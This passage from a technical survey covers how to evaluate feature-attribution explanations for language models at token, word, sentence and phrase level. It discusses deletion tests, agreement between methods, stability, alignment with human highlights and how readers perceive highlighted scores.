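Removing five random sentences lowers the model's output as much as removing the five top-ranked tokens, because sentences contain more text. Removing the same share of the text for each explanation eliminates this advantage of longer units. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this, stopping at 20% of the text.

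Equal shares have the opposite bias. The top sentence here is the best one, but removing it lowers the output by only 2.0 because most of its tokens are filler. An equal-share test shows which unit locates the evidence in the least text. Comparing the top sentence with other sentences tests whether a sentence-level explanation is right.

The random units used for comparison need to have as many tokens as the top units. Suppose the top five words have three tokens each and a typical word has 1.3. Deleting the top five then removes 15 tokens, while deleting five random words removes about 6.5, so deleting the top words would probably change the model's output more even if the scores were meaningless. The random units should also be whole words, because deleting three arbitrary tokens can leave fragments of words. Repeating the random draw about 20 times shows how often random units do as well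 as the top units.

The bias can reverse in real data. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared sentence scores with token scores on four classifiers from the BERT family and three datasets. One test removed units in order of their SHAP scores until the predicted label changed. For BERT on film reviews, this took 15% of the tokens with token scores and 61% with sentence scores. The reviews average ten sentences and 232 words, so the label changed after roughly six sentences or 35 tokens. Sentence scores therefore do better by the number of units removed, but worse by the amount of text removed.

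The same test is much fairer when both explanations use the same unit. Zafar and colleagues scored sentences by running SHAP on whole sentences and by adding up SHAP token scores. The whole-sentence scores required less deletion in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 4 to 17 percentage points. This is rare direct evidence that the merged game and the sum differ on real text, but the gap has two explanations. The test removes whole sentences, as the merged game does, and the token scores were noisier because they came from a small sample of subsets.

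Comparing models with different tokenizers needs one more control. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) shows the problem in DNA models. Its deletion test replaces one letter at a time with an N. DNABERT-2, which uses BPE, splits a 512-letter sequence into 111.5 tokens on average, but into 445.9 after 300 replacements. HyenaDNA uses one token per letter and stays at 513 tokens throughout. DNABERT-2's curve therefore reflects both the lost evidence and the new split. The paper recommends changing the same number of letters for both models in each round, while removing whole tokens from the model with longer ones. For text, one can change the same number of characters for each model and record the token count after each step.

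A little noise can also change the deletion order when scores are close. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that this can hurt its own attribution method in deletion tests, because the method spreads scores over many words. The pieces of a word can have similar scores too, and removing whole words at least prevents noise from affecting which piece is removed first.

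### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods often rank different tokens highest for the same prediction. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested whether the methods at least select the same phrases. They trained DistilBERT on the e-SNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran six methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME and SHAP's PartitionExplainer.

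The methods ranked different kinds of words highest. Punctuation took up about 10% of the top four places for gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients, but not for the other three methods. The test data contained 1,963 noun phrases of the form "the ships" that several methods had selected. Plain gradients selected the noun in 99% of them. In nearly half of those cases, gradient times input selected the determiner, such as "the". At token level this counts as disagreement, although both methods selected a word from the same phrase.

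Kamp and colleagues then used a chunker, a program that cuts a sentence into short phrases, or spans, that don't overlap. The average input had 24.4 tokens in 15.3 spans. Each method picked the tokens whose scores were above the average and higher than both neighbours' scores, so the number of picks varied by input. A span counted as picked if the method picked at least one token inside it. To measure agreement between two methods, they counted each unit that both picked as 1 and each unit that only one picked as 0.5. The average over these units was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans.

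Chance explains much of this increase. If two methods each pick a share $p$ of the units at random, their agreement is about

$$\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The agreement expected by chance rises with $p$, the share of units picked, and the same picks cover a larger share of the spans than of the tokens. In an average input, four tokens are 16% of the tokens but fall into 23% of the spans. Kamp and colleagues simulated random picks at these shares and got a chance agreement of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans. The methods' lead over chance is 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for spans.

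However, these baselines assume four picks, and the flexible rule makes more. For integrated gradients, the rule raised the number of spans from 3.7 to 6.9. Kamp and colleagues also ran a stricter baseline that shuffled each method's own scores and applied the same rule. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. The lead over this baseline is about 0.03 at both levels, so spans bring no clear gain.

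Integrated gradients and gradient times input often agreed no more with other methods than with their own shuffled scores. When Kamp and colleagues raised the threshold to the average of only the positive scores, every method beat its baseline for both tokens and spans.

Span agreement can also hide a difference between methods. If one method picks "not" in "not very good" and another picks "good", they agree perfectly on the span but explain the model's negative prediction differently. Kamp and colleagues warn that choosing a modifier instead of the main word may matter more in tasks other than theirs. It is best to report agreement for both tokens and spans, each with its shuffled baseline.

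Some differences between two attribution methods' results come from the set-up, not the methods. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same unit, then comparing their baselines and how they remove text, and finally estimating the sampling error with more runs. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a disagreement between methods.

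### Stability

An explanation should change little if one retrains the same model from different random starting weights, but a lot if one replaces the trained weights with random ones. Zafar and colleagues used both tests to compare sentences with tokens. They trained each classifier twice and made a third copy with random weights in the layers after the encoder. They measured the overlap between the top 25% of units in two explanations by dividing the number of shared units by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets.

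With SHAP, sentences did better than tokens. The two trained models overlapped more on sentences than on tokens in 8 of the 12 combinations, and overlap with the random copy was lower for sentences in 10 of the 12. For BERT on film reviews, the two trained models had identical top sentences in 53% of cases but never identical top tokens.

Some of this advantage comes from having fewer units. The medical abstracts in the study average eight sentences, so the top quarter is two sentences. Two random pairs out of eight have no sentence in common 54% of the time. An average abstract has 184 words, and two random quarters of them almost always share some words, with a typical overlap of 14%. Sentences will therefore tend to look more different from the random copy by chance alone. For the film reviews, the overlap with the random copy was zero in 49% of cases for sentences and 8% for tokens. The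 sentence figure is within the range expected by chance for texts of eight to ten sentences.

The 53% rate of identical top sentences is well above chance, since two pairs drawn at random from eight sentences match only 4% of the time. The Wikipedia articles are a better test of the unit because they average 117 sentences. On these articles, sentence attributions still differed more from the random copy than token attributions did, but token attributions were more stable between the two trained models for all four classifiers.

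The result also depended on the method. With integrated gradients, summing token scores over each sentence mostly raised the overlap between the trained models. But it also raised the overlap with the random copy in 10 of 12 cases, so sentence scores did worse than token scores on that test.

Zafar and colleagues also ran SHAP ten times on the same input and model. Scoring whole sentences raised the overlap between runs by 12 to 67 percentage points. A review of ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets, and the study allowed about 2,068 model evaluations, enough to cover every subset and remove the sampling noise. Sentence scores made by adding up token scores were less stable than the token scores themselves in 8 of 12 cases, so the gain comes from scoring fewer units rather than from displaying larger ones.

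Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on a current language model. The closest recent test is in *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces an agent's output to the earlier parts of the conversation it depends on. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 conversations, the effect of using sentences instead of words depended on the attribution method. With averaged attention weights, sentences worked better in the variants that trace a chain of several steps. The paper attributes this to attention concentrating on punctuation and special tokens, since a sentence averages out these spikes while a single function word can dominate a short segment. Another method needed so many more runs with word-level segments that using them was impractical at scale.

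Other recent studies measure the stability of token scores but don't test coarser units. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Ten prompts is a small sample, and all three models are now old.

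*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared ten copies of a language model with slightly perturbed weights and ranked the tokens by attention. In 88% of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order of the two flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. With fine-tuning instead of perturbation, 14.5% of the pairs were unstable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, since attention weights are not Shapley values. Still, it suggests a reason to score phrases. Neighbours such as "very" and "good" carry overlapping information, so a small change to the model can shift credit from one to the other. If the credit stays inside the phrase, the phrase's total doesn't change. One can test this by computing the rank correlation between the scores from two versions of the model, once for words and once for phrases, and comparing each with a shuffled baseline.

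### Agreement with human phrase labels

Jin and colleagues tested attribution scores by comparing them with human phrase labels, but a match shows only that the scores are plausible. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that relies on something outside the region people marked, while the explanation highlights the marked region. The explanation then matches the labels perfectly but doesn't show what the model relied on.

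People tend to mark complete phrases, so widening every highlighted token to its full phrase can raise an explanation's match with human highlights without adding any information about the model. This doesn't always happen. Kamp and colleagues found that agreement between methods and human highlights stayed about the same when they moved from tokens to spans.

A planted cue is a better standard for checking an explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that adds a known word to the training data as a shortcut to the label, checks that the trained model uses it, and then checks whether the explanation ranks it near the top. To test word scores, one could plant a word that the tokenizer splits into several pieces and see which rule for combining the pieces' scores ranks the word highest. To test phrase scores, one could plant a pair of words that predicts the label only when both are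 present. For a large model that one can't retrain, one can plant an instruction in the prompt instead, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did to test sentence scores.

### How readers see the scores

Accurate scores can still mislead if the display distorts them. Zafar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Some saw plain text, some saw 10% of the text highlighted in individual words, and others saw 10% highlighted in whole sentences.

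| Highlighting | Accuracy, film reviews | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Average time for 50 Wikipedia texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 | 38 minutes |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 | 34 minutes |

The paper concludes that sentences work significantly better than tokens, but neither of its accuracy tests met the corrected threshold of 0.017 (p = 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia). Each worker labelled 50 texts, so the 2,150 film review labels come from about 43 people, and a test that treats the labels as independent overstates the evidence. On film reviews, readers did worse with either kind of highlighting than with none. The study also scored split words, such as "ailments" (three pieces in BERT), by averaging the scores of their pieces. Summing the scores might have helped readers in the word condition more.

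Neighbouring words also affect how important a word looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed 100 people 150 Wikipedia sentences with the words coloured by importance, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence was to the model. The word's own colour was by far the strongest influence. But when the colours were random and the word formed a phrase with the one on its left, ratings moved towards the colour of that neighbour. A strongly coloured "New" can therefore make "York" look more important than its own colour implies. When the neighbour was unrelated, ratings moved away from its colour.

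With SHAP scores instead of random ones, the effect within phrases came from the neighbouring word on the right, and its direction depended on how strongly the word itself was coloured. A simple correction to the colours is therefore unlikely to work. Jacovi and colleagues present the study as proof that such effects exist in one common setting, English text read by crowdworkers, and don't claim that they hold elsewhere.

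The study also confirmed that a word's length affects its rating. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) had found this effect earlier and suggests that the larger coloured area causes it. Tenney and colleagues raised the same concern about long segments. A ranked list of units with a bar for each score avoids the problem, since the length of a bar doesn't depend on the length of the text. If a phrase had one colour and one number, readers also wouldn't have to combine the colours of its words, though neither study tested this.

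In some languages, an attribution plot can make the words unreadable. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested SHAP and LIME plots in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written right to left. The scores were correct, but the plotting library Matplotlib drew the letters in the wrong order and did not join them in the three languages that use Arabic script. Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as plot labels, read them back with text-recognition software and counted the wrong characters. The error rate, where 0 is perfect, was 0.82 for Arabic, 0.84 for Persian and Hebrew, and 0.98 for Urdu.

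Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixes this. Error rates for Arabic and Persian fall to about 0.01, and those for Hebrew (0.15) and Urdu (0.34) come close to the limit of what the recognition software can read. But the update breaks a common workaround that reorders the letters before plotting, because the new version reorders them again. The error rate for Arabic then rises from 0.01 to 0.84 without warning. Anyone who used the workaround should remove it after updating.

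Subword pieces in Arabic script have to be joined into whole words before plotting, even if the software draws the script correctly. Zia and Malik point out that Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so a fragment of a word has no valid form of its own. They did not face this problem themselves because their classifiers used whole words and pairs of words as features. They also tested only whether software could read the labels, and left a study with native speakers to future work.

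### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a general ten-item checklist for attribution studies. One item is to report the unit, the grouping and any change made for display, such as taking absolute values, rescaling or hiding small scores. A word-level or phrase-level explanation needs more detail on how token scores become unit scores. The table lists six entries, filled in for the study by Zafar and colleagues.

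| Entry | What to state | Zafar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What receives one score | Tokens and sentences; words in the reader study |
| Mapping | How tokens are assigned to units, including punctuation and special tokens | Pieces merged into words; the spaCy library finds the sentences |
| Combining rule | The rule, or that the unit was scored as a whole | Mean for words; sum or whole-unit scoring for sentences |
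| Tokenizer | Its name and version, plus any chat template | The one supplied with each model, such as WordPiece for BERT |
| Removal method | Deletion, placeholder or replacement, and whether it acts on the text or the token ids | Each removed token replaced with the unknown-word token |
| Second rule | Which results change under another combining rule | For sentences, summing instead of whole-unit scoring removes most of the gain in stability between runs; for words, only the mean |
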